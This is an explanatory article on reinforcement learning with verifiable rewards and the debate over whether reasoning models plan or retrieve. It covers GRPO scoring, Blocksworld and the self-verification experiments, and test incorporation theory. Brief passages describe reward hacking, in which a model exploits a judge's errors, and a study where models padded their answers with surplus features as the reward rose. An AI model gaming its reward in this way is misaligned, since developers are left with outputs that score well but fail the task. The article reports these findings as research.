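# Do reasoning models trained on checkable answers learn to plan, or only retrieve better?

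## How language models are trained on problems with checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before its final answer. Developers produce such models mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that passed. OpenAI announced the first widely known example, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both models did far better on competition mathematics than their developers' earlier models. Researchers still disagree about what the training changed, and much of the disagreement stems from details of the procedure.

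### Predicting text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They adjust the model's parameters until it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next, given the text before it. This objective does not measure whether the text is true or solves a problem. The result is a base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

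*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from ordinary web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose. The base model had therefore processed many worked solutions before any reinforcement learning began, and both sides of the later argument cite this fact.

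Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, make the same point about language models in general. Pretraining text already contains step-by-step solutions from educational pages and other sources, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of a prompt is often enough to make a model produce one. They add that these solutions almost always look reasonable but are often wrong.

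At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore diverge within a few words, one setting up an equation and the other trying small cases, and end in different answers. The model thus has a success rate on each problem, which reinforcement learning aims to raise.

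### The verifier and a single update

A verifier is a program outside the model that checks whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project on the later stages of training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second neural network on people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a fixed checking function. For grade-school word problems, the function extracted the final number from the model's output and compared it with the stored answer. The reward was 10 for a match and 0 otherwise.

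DeepSeek used the same kind of verifier. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known result. Its programs had to compile and pass a set of test cases. In other fields, a plan validator or a proof checker can check the answers. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because, in its experience, long training against such a judge leads to reward hacking, in which the model produces outputs that score highly because of the judge's errors and not because they are good.

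DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The correct ones receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, so the group average is 0.25. The algorithm then gives each attempt a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

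The standard deviation here is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that, given the text before them, the tokens of the two correct attempts become slightly more probable and those of the six wrong attempts slightly less probable. The updated model then attempts other problems.

The size of the push depends on how many attempts in the group succeeded:

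| Correct attempts out of eight | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets the strongest reinforcement. To keep updates small, the algorithm caps how far each one can usefully change an attempt's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Some later variants drop the penalty, including DAPO, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes and builds on. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of its two reasoning models, for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

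In the first row of the table, all eight attempts fail, so every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The algorithm has no better attempt to move the model towards. The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a study of small models, left its best-taught model out of the reinforcement learning stage because that model already earned the maximum reward, so its attempts no longer differed in score.

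A hard problem yields a signal only when at least one attempt in its group succeeds. If the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and a group of 16 about 15%. At one success in ten thousand, a group of 16 contains one only 0.16% of the time. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k, and researchers use it to compare models before and after training. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on a base model that can already produce a correct solution within a feasible number of guesses. The base model doesn't have to meet this condition for every problem, however, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Updates from easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one until it also begins to yield a signal.

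### A reward for the outcome only

The verifier checks the final answer and ignores the text between the question and that answer. We call this text the trace, without assuming that it records how the model arrived at the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues use a similarly neutral term, "derivational trace", instead of the more common "chain of thought".

In the example above, every token of a correct attempt gets the same score of +1.73. If the attempt contains a false step that a later mistake cancels, the algorithm reinforces the false step too. When a sound argument ends with an arithmetic slip, all its tokens get −0.58. Over millions of attempts, good steps should appear more often in correct traces than in wrong ones, so training should reinforce them on average. But the procedure never checks whether a particular step is valid. R1-Zero's only other reward was for putting the working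 and the answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraints on the content of the trace, hypothesising that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find.

The reasoning traces grew steadily longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over earlier steps. DeepSeek describes this as reflection and verification emerging without instruction. The wording alone cannot establish that the model was reflecting or verifying because, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue, pretraining text also contains people thinking aloud, and a language model can imitate their style.

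Training with a reward also encourages whatever the reward measures, which may not be what its designers want. The small models in *Procedure without Judgment* had to cite a sufficient set of features with no surplus ones. The checking contained no errors, but the first version of the reward gave more weight to including enough features than to leaving out surplus ones. Within 25 training steps, the reward had risen by 0.012, while the share of exactly minimal answers had fallen from 58% to 33% and the average surplus had grown from 0.5 to 2 features.

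### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI presented o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The headline result was on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad whose answers are all numbers. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for o1 to use on each answer. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm and hid the raw traces from users, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from other differences between the models.

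DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek's paper reports that the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Reinforcement learning was the only training between the two scores, so R1-Zero is better evidence than o1 of what this kind of training does.

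R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So for R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected outputs. The readable examples lowered accuracy at first, and an early version of R1 scored only 59.0% on the AIME, below R1-Zero. Later stages raised the score to 79.8%, above R1-Zero's.

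RLVR does not always produce gains this large. In Tülu 3, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school word problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, but left a 70-billion-parameter model's score at 93.5%. Both models had already been through two other rounds of training, and the larger one had little room to improve on that test.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains its own reasoning models this way. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated tasks used in this training.

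### Copied traces and checks at the time of use

Many models called reasoning models never went through this procedure. Their developers instead used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict, token by token, text written by a stronger model. DeepSeek made a family of distilled models from existing open models of 1.5 billion parameters and up. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen-based ones were trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. For small models, distillation works better than direct reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own comparison, in which a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45.

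One reason may be that a trace from a teacher supplies a target for every token, whereas a verifier supplies one verdict for a trace that may run to thousands of tokens. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls the verifier's feedback weak but scalable and lists as an open question when such binary rewards are enough.

RLVR and distillation are similar in that both fine-tune a model on generated output. Kambhampati and colleagues describe RLVR as a loop in which the model generates attempts, a verifier weights them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. In distillation, the output comes from a teacher model instead. RLVR can only reinforce traces that the model itself has produced, while a distilled student can learn solutions that it would never have come up with. A distilled model's success on new kinds of problem is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement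 learning could have taught it to solve them.

Verifiers and other selection methods can also be used after training, while the model is in use, and the results then reflect the combined system. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 using public test cases, tests that the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing 50 at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's own grader then sorted the good programs from the bad.

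OpenAI also reported 93% for o1 on the AIME, but it got that figure by ranking 1,000 attempts per problem with a learned scoring function. The comparable single-attempt figure is the 74% above. R1 runs without a verifier and produces text one token at a time, as its base model did, so whatever it gained from training lies in the changed token probabilities.

DeepSeek's paper supports two descriptions of that gain. In the introduction, DeepSeek proposes that unrestricted reinforcement learning can bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". In the appendix, it explains that the base model could already generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. The second description fits the view of Kambhampati and colleagues, who have long characterised language models as engines of approximate retrieval that complete a prompt by recombining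 patterns from their training data. They say "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond that. Does a model trained in this way plan, in the sense of working out a sequence of steps that fits the problem, or does it only retrieve better, more reliably producing solutions that its base model could already produce occasionally?

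## The view that language models retrieve instead of planning

The idea that language models retrieve is older than reasoning models. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, arrived at it after his group tested GPT-3 and its successors on planning problems from 2022 onwards. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls the retrieval approximate because a language model reconstructs a probable completion word by word, whereas a database returns stored records exactly. He argues that models write new sentences, and also make things up, because they mix patterns from many texts. He thinks planning requires searching through possible solutions and checking that the chosen one works, and this process involves neither.

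### Memorisation, interpolation and learned procedures

Approximate retrieval is broader than verbatim memorisation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a good reply to anything a questioner might type. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats this machine as the extreme case of retrieval. Nobody could build one for long conversations because the table of replies grows exponentially with the conversation's length, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out. Language models cannot store even all their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If that figure held for the base model of DeepSeek-R1, the model would have room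 for about 0.16 bits per training token, far too little to store the text word for word. Models do reproduce some passages exactly, but Kambhampati's claim does not depend on this.

Approximate retrieval is also different from interpolation in the strict sense. In that sense, a new example is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the region inside a skin stretched tightly around all the data points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside that region. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that most test examples do fall inside it when the region is measured in the activity of a network's last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that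 accuracy is more closely related to how near a test example is to the training examples than to whether it lies inside the region. Nearness to the training examples is closer to what Kambhampati means by approximate retrieval.

A learned procedure, such as long multiplication, applies the same steps to any numbers, including unfamiliar ones. Kambhampati's slides for the talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) contrast learning a procedure with finding a shortcut, using the example of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. A network trained on many random instances might discover the Davis–Putnam procedure, which settles any instance systematically, but Kambhampati thinks it would more probably find a shortcut. Random instances switch sharply from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable once the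 ratio of conditions to variables passes a threshold, so a network that had learned this threshold would usually be right without looking for an assignment.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training text behind particular answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an output would change if a document had carried more or less weight in training. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters, and neither had gone through RLVR. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared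 there. Documents that influenced one calculation of a slope tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of them demonstrated the method in formulae or code.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval. It is certainly unlike looking up a stored answer, but approximate retrieval doesn't require one. A model that follows the pattern of a worked solution and substitutes new numbers would fit both their description and that of approximate retrieval. The questions were also easy (two-step sums, slopes and linear equations), of kinds on which the models already scored at least 80%, and could be solved by a known method without any search.

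### Planning and knowing about plans

Kambhampati takes his notion of planning from classical AI. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A correct plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions met when its turn comes. A program called VAL can check any proposed plan by following the actions in order.

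The usual example is Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The two parts of the goal interfere because moving B onto C first buries A, which has to end up on top, while clearing A and putting it on B first traps B, which still has to go onto C. A correct plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, and Kambhampati's slides present it as a problem that early language models got wrong.

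A model can know a lot about plans without being able to assemble one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, give the example of a wedding plan. A model can list the usual steps, and the list looks good because nobody executes it literally. An executable plan has to handle interactions between its steps. When the group graded GPT-4's plans leniently, ignoring preconditions and any facts that an action made false, more passed. About a quarter still missed the goal, so interactions were only part of the problem. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) divides planning into eight tasks, such as deciding which actions are possible, working out the state that follows an action and judging whether a plan reaches its goal. It reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities.

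A plan counts as correct no matter how it was found, so a system that had stored the answer to the three-block problem would pass. Kambhampati compares this with the old interview question of why manhole covers are round, which tested candidates' reasoning until they began to prepare for it. Distinguishing a system that plans from one that retrieves stored answers requires changing the problem.

### What the view predicts

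One way to test for retrieval is to disguise the names in a planning problem. New names make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using the formal description, but a system that relies on resemblance to familiar text should do worse. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony", while the logical structure stays the same. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems with the original names and almost none with the disguised ones. Kambhampati's group also gave five people one disguised problem each, with a $15 bonus for success because the puzzles take effort. All five succeeded, but the sample is tiny. A drop in accuracy could come from difficulty tracking odd names as well as from failed retrieval.

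Larger problems provide another test. Four labelled blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, so training text can cover only a tiny share of the larger problems. A model that only retrieves should fail beyond familiar sizes, while a sound procedure would still work. Some decline is only weak evidence of retrieval, though, because small errors add up over longer plans. A model that executed a correct procedure with 99% reliability per step would complete 10 steps without error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

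If language models retrieve instead of planning, they should also be poor judges of their own answers. For a program that searches, checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that checking should not be easier for a model that retrieves, because it guesses the verdict just as it guesses the solution. Such a model should criticise well only where its training text contained plenty of corrections as well as correct answers.

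Kambhampati and colleagues also argue, without relying on experiments, that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This is persuasive when the answer is a single token. But a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering does thousands of times as much computation, and the argument puts no useful limit on what it could work out in that time.

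### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

Stechly and colleagues tested the prediction about self-judgement on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, more than a year before o1. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The other two tasks were ordinary and disguised Blocksworld.

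GPT-4 first proposed an answer, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise the software added the criticism to the history and prompted GPT-4 to try again, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an outside verifier that never errs replaced GPT-4 as the judge. In some of these runs it reported only that an answer was wrong, and in others it also named the first error. In a last variation, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the software repeated the original question up to 15 times until the verifier accepted an answer.

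| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Verifier, no details | Verifier names first error | Fresh attempts with verifier | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 97% |

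The last column comes from a separate count of GPT-4's verdicts, which explain most of the drop in performance. In graph colouring, the model rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so it passed over good colourings and finished with worse ones. Its overall accuracy as a judge doesn't reveal this problem. On disguised Blocksworld, its verdicts were right 79.6% of the time, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, because 397 of the 500 plans were wrong.

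Self-judgement did help GPT-4 in ordinary Blocksworld, raising its accuracy from 40% to 55%. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones, much better than guessing, although the full self-judgement loop did not help there. GPT-4 therefore had some ability to check answers in Blocksworld, but lost it when the names changed. It would show this pattern if it relied on retrieval, but also if it used a checking procedure that unfamiliar names disrupt.

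Stechly and colleagues also conclude that the content of the feedback hardly mattered, since fresh attempts did about as well as guided ones. But their Blocksworld results don't fit this conclusion well. Accuracy was 60% when GPT-4 was told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when it was told where the first error was, a large gap even for a sample of 100 problems. The model could evidently use a specific correction, at least on familiar material.

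### LLM-Modulo

Based on these results, Kambhampati's group proposes LLM-Modulo, a framework in which a language model writes a candidate plan and a separate set of critics checks it. Hard critics, such as VAL or a simulator, test whether the plan is correct. Soft critics judge its style, and can be language models themselves. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the hard critics accept a plan or it reaches its limit on rounds.

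Any plan the loop returns is correct according to the critics' description of the world. But the loop isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because the language model has to propose a correct one first. With VAL as critic and up to 15 rounds, accuracy reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, another standard planning domain, but only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, where the model seldom proposed a plausible plan. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7%, critics raised performance roughly sixfold.

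Classical planners solve Blocksworld with far less computation than this loop. The group argues for using a language model because planners accept only problems written in a formal language, whereas a model accepts requests in ordinary words and can help write the formal description. They keep people out of the inner loop because a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it, much as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans unwittingly gave him the answers to sums. Even without such help, the loop's success is evidence only that the model can propose a solution, not that it can recognise one.

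### Whether any result could count against the view

Kambhampati holds that using a shortcut is not reasoning unless one can establish from first principles that the result is correct. Few adults could do that for long multiplication, yet with enough patience they can multiply any two numbers by applying a method and times tables they have memorized. A classical planner also follows a procedure that its programmers supplied. A system that retrieves a procedure from memory can therefore still be planning, provided it then carries out steps that fit the problem in front of it.

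One result in Kambhampati's own slides is a borderline case between retrieval and planning. The prompt showed a language model how to stack three blocks in alphabetical order and how to take a three-block stack apart. The model then solved 12 of 12 stacking problems and 59 of 60 unstacking problems with 4 to 15 blocks. Kambhampati finds this unsurprising because models are good at mimicking patterns. But a pattern that extends correctly from three blocks to fifteen is hard to distinguish from a simple procedure. It still isn't planning in the full sense, because the fixed order determines every move, so there is nothing to search for.

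The concept of retrieval becomes too broad when it covers training. In 2024 Kambhampati wrote that fine-tuning a model on planning problems, even if it worked, would merely convert planning into memory-based retrieval. Kambhampati and colleagues later described the training of reasoning models as compiling reasoning into retrieval. If that description applies no matter what the trained model can do, no success after training counts against it. Millière and Buckner describe a related error, the Redescription Fallacy, which is to infer that a system cannot have some ability because a simpler description of its workings, such as next-token prediction, is also true. It would be the same error to conclude that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. They suggest starting from the hypothesis that a model only looks things up, then seeking evidence that refutes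 it.

Defenders of the models can protect their position in the same way. Stechly and colleagues complain that when a model does badly, its defenders say nobody trained it on such problems, and when it does well, they say it generalises.

Kambhampati has nonetheless proposed a test that could refute his view, using disguised names. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he still holds approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis. He places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer pattern matching, and thinks models mostly don't learn the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses one set of negative results, from Apple, as the product of a quirk in now-obsolete models. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, sets aside the word "reasoning" and wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably.

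If "retrieval" means only that a model's output depends on its training, then every learner retrieves, people included, and the word decides nothing. The narrower claim is that success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training text. Evidence can count against that claim if a model, working without an outside verifier, does any of the following:

- It solves freshly disguised problems about as often as the familiar originals.
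- It solves problems larger than any it trained on, and its accuracy falls no faster than occasional slips would explain.
- It tells right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar problems well enough to improve its final answers.

Novelty is a weaker test of planning, because a model can produce a new plan or proof by recombining old patterns. A new result is stronger evidence when many steps have to fit together and few of the possible combinations work. Passing any of these tests would be evidence about the trained model, but we would also have to give the base model the same test before crediting RLVR with the ability.

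## The argument that training builds the verifier's judgement into the model

In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and a verifier rejects the bad ones while the system is in use. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe RLVR as moving a similar loop into training. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier article, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, that this training amounts to "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". In computing, compiling means translating a program into a form that runs faster.

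The two works are easy to confuse because the preprint server arXiv holds both under one identifier. Version 1 is the 2025 article, which contains the argument about retrieval. The position paper that replaced it, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, mainly argues against treating traces as thoughts.

### The premises

The 2025 argument has four premises:

1. Reasoning models have improved mostly on tasks that have verifiers.
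2. The verifier can only select among solutions that the base model already samples.
3. The update makes the selected solutions more likely, and no verifier checks the answers at run time, when the model is in use.
4. Accuracy fades on problems larger than those in training, so developers have to repeat the process with larger ones.

On this view, a trained model retrieves the solution to a larger problem instead of working it out, and each round of training lets it do so over a somewhat longer "inference horizon" (the article's term). Distillation extends the process, because DeepSeek also used verifiers when preparing R1's outputs as training data for other models.

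### Moving the test into the generator

Kambhampati and colleagues cite a dictum that AI researchers attribute to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that intelligence is shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. This fits awkwardly with their conclusion, because if the dictum is right, compiling the verifier into the model is intelligence. In this case, though, the training algorithm does the shifting, rather than the model itself.

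Dietterich and Bennett developed the idea in the mid-1980s in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*. In one example, a program finds all pairs of full brothers in a family-tree database. The crudest version lists every combination of two possible brothers, a mother and a father, then tests whether the relationships hold. With 1,000 people, that makes a trillion combinations. A better version takes each male in turn, looks up his parents and then considers only his father's children. With 500 males and three children per father, it examines at most 1,500 combinations. It no longer needs part of the test because the generator doesn't produce candidates that would fail that part.

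The programmer who makes this improvement can read the test, whereas RLVR has only the test's verdicts. Dietterich and Bennett explain why that matters. A perfect combination safe can be opened only by trying combinations one by one, because a failed attempt rules out only that combination. In a guessing game with the replies "too high" and "too low", each reply narrows the range, so finding a number between 1 and 100 takes at most seven guesses. A pass-or-fail verdict on a single mathematics problem is closer to the feedback from the safe. But training covers many problems with common structure. If the combinations of a thousand safes all followed from their serial numbers by one rule, a record of which attempts had worked could reveal the rule.

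RLVR also gives a weaker result than building part of the test into the generator. Bennett and Dietterich point out in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* that everything a generator modified in this way produces is certain to satisfy that part of the test. RLVR only shifts probabilities, so a model that has passed millions of checks can still give a wrong answer to the next problem. This is why Kambhampati and colleagues recommend using reasoning models as more accurate generators inside LLM-Modulo while keeping the outside verifier. Bennett and Dietterich also note that a crude generator can be reused for a different problem by swapping the test, and that specialising the generator removes this flexibility.

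Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, observed that some learning programs become more efficient but appear completely static if one looks only at what they know, where "knowledge" means the ability to compute the right answer, however long it takes. By that definition, a base model with a verifier and unlimited guesses already knows every solution it could sample, and RLVR teaches it nothing. But a program that types random characters would also know every solution, so the definition is too broad to settle whether RLVR teaches the model anything unless the number of attempts is limited.

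### Objections to the premises

The first premise gives little reason to favour retrieval over reasoning, because training improves what it rewards, and a model that was learning to reason would also improve most where the feedback was reliable. The category of tasks with verifiers is also loosely defined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes learned and hybrid verifiers, such as a system that runs a program's tests and then has a learned judge rate its style or safety. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent improvements in writing and dialogue, where no exact checker exists.

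The second premise is true of a single update but not of training as a whole, because each update changes what the model samples next. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each of them 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, it takes both in one attempt out of 10,000. Now suppose training on easier problems rewards each step separately, until the model takes each 30% of the time. It then takes both in 9% of attempts, which is often enough for the verifier to select some of them.

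Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, took repeated updates much further, though with ordinary next-token training instead of reinforcement learning. They trained a small network, with 14 million parameters, on two million correct sums of numbers up to 16 digits long. The network then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and they trained it on its own answers. After they repeated this one digit at a time, the network could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The digits ran units first, which makes carrying easier.

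Kambhampati and colleagues interpret this result as incremental compilation of a verifier's signal. That is hard to reconcile with the addition experiment, in which nothing checked the answers beyond 16 digits and the network trained on all of them, right or wrong. The only outside help was the correct shorter sums and a schedule that gradually raised the difficulty. The same method failed on multiplication and mazes because errors accumulated from round to round. Lee and colleagues fixed this by filtering the answers by length and majority vote, again without an outside verifier. So training can extend a skill beyond the answers a verifier has checked, at least when the task is simple or the model's mistakes are easy to filter out.

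The third premise is correct about R1, but the lack of a run-time check can't show that a system retrieves, because a compiled algorithm is still an algorithm. A naive sorting program tries arrangements of a list until one passes a test for order. Dietterich and Bennett list quicksort among the methods that researchers have derived by moving tests into generators. Quicksort splits the list into smaller and larger items, then does the same to each part. It computes the sorted list without ever testing whether the result is in order. The premise also doesn't rule out that a reasoning model might check its own work in the trace.

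People also fail on long problems, so the fading in the fourth premise doesn't by itself show retrieval. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper may well make a mistake, but not because they haven't memorised the answer. The need for repeated training is better evidence of retrieval. A pupil who has learned long multiplication with three-digit numbers doesn't need another course for four-digit ones, whereas the addition network went through a round of training for each extra digit. But Lee and colleagues found that progress accelerated in some experiments, as the networks came to benefit more from harder examples. If the networks had been memorising individual sums, progress should have slowed sharply, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible pairs by 100.

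The argument shows that RLVR moves work from run time into the parameters, but it doesn't show that the parameters then store solutions rather than a method for finding them.

### Multiplication as a table and as a procedure

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on multiplication with written working. One of their examples, with the digits put back in the usual order, is 59,843 × 841. A system could answer it from a table of all products of five-digit and three-digit numbers, which would need 81 million entries. Or it could follow the procedure taught in schools:

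- 59,843 × 1 = 59,843
- 59,843 × 40 = 2,393,720
- 59,843 × 800 = 47,874,400
- total = 50,327,963

Long multiplication needs only the products of single digits and rules for shifting, carrying and adding. A verifier that compares the final number with a stored answer would reward both systems equally, so a high training score does not distinguish them.

Withholding some products from training would help distinguish a table from a procedure. An exact table has no entry for a withheld product. An approximate one might combine nearby entries. For example, 60,000 × 840 is 50,400,000, which gives the right first two digits, and 3 × 1 gives the right last digit, but the digits in between would probably be wrong. The procedure gets all the digits right. Longer numbers would also help distinguish the two. The table fails as soon as the numbers exceed its range, while a procedure that gets 99.9% of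 its single-digit products right, and makes no other errors, would be correct on about 98% of five-digit pairs and 67% of twenty-digit pairs.

Errors can also help show whether a system follows a procedure or looks up answers in a table. Brown and VanLehn (1980) argued in *Repair Theory* that people's systematic errors in a skill arise when they improvise around gaps in an incomplete procedure. A system that always lost the carry from the tens column would get exactly the products that need that carry wrong, and by a predictable amount. Faulty table entries would not follow this pattern. Researchers can also change the written working, for example by raising the last partial product by 100. A system that relies on its written steps should then give a total that is 100 too high, while one that uses a table would give the same answer as before. Experiments that swap whole traces apply the same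 idea to reasoning models.

Real systems may well combine the two, as people do when they use memorised times tables to work out larger products, and a language model could have memorised far more than a person. The useful measurement is then how far its accuracy extends beyond what it could have memorised.

### Three meanings of internalized verification

A model could learn a procedure for producing correct answers perfectly and still be unable to judge whether someone else's answer is correct. Quicksort, for example, always outputs a sorted list, but it has no step that checks whether a given list is sorted. "Internalized verification" can therefore mean that the model makes better first guesses, checks its work explicitly in the trace, or has an internal signal of correctness.

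Better first guesses are the easiest to demonstrate. The trained model has to solve more new problems than its base model with one attempt at each. That requires no improvement in judgement, and Chen and colleagues found that judgement doesn't always improve. They took three small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained one copy of each with RLVR to solve mathematics problems. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own answers were correct. The models then judged solutions by a distilled version of R1:

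| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve judgement to the same degree. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest model's judgement improved nearly as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. The conclusion may not extend to models the size of R1, which is almost a hundred times larger. The smallest model is also a poor test because it had not learned much. Training to solve raised its majority-vote accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

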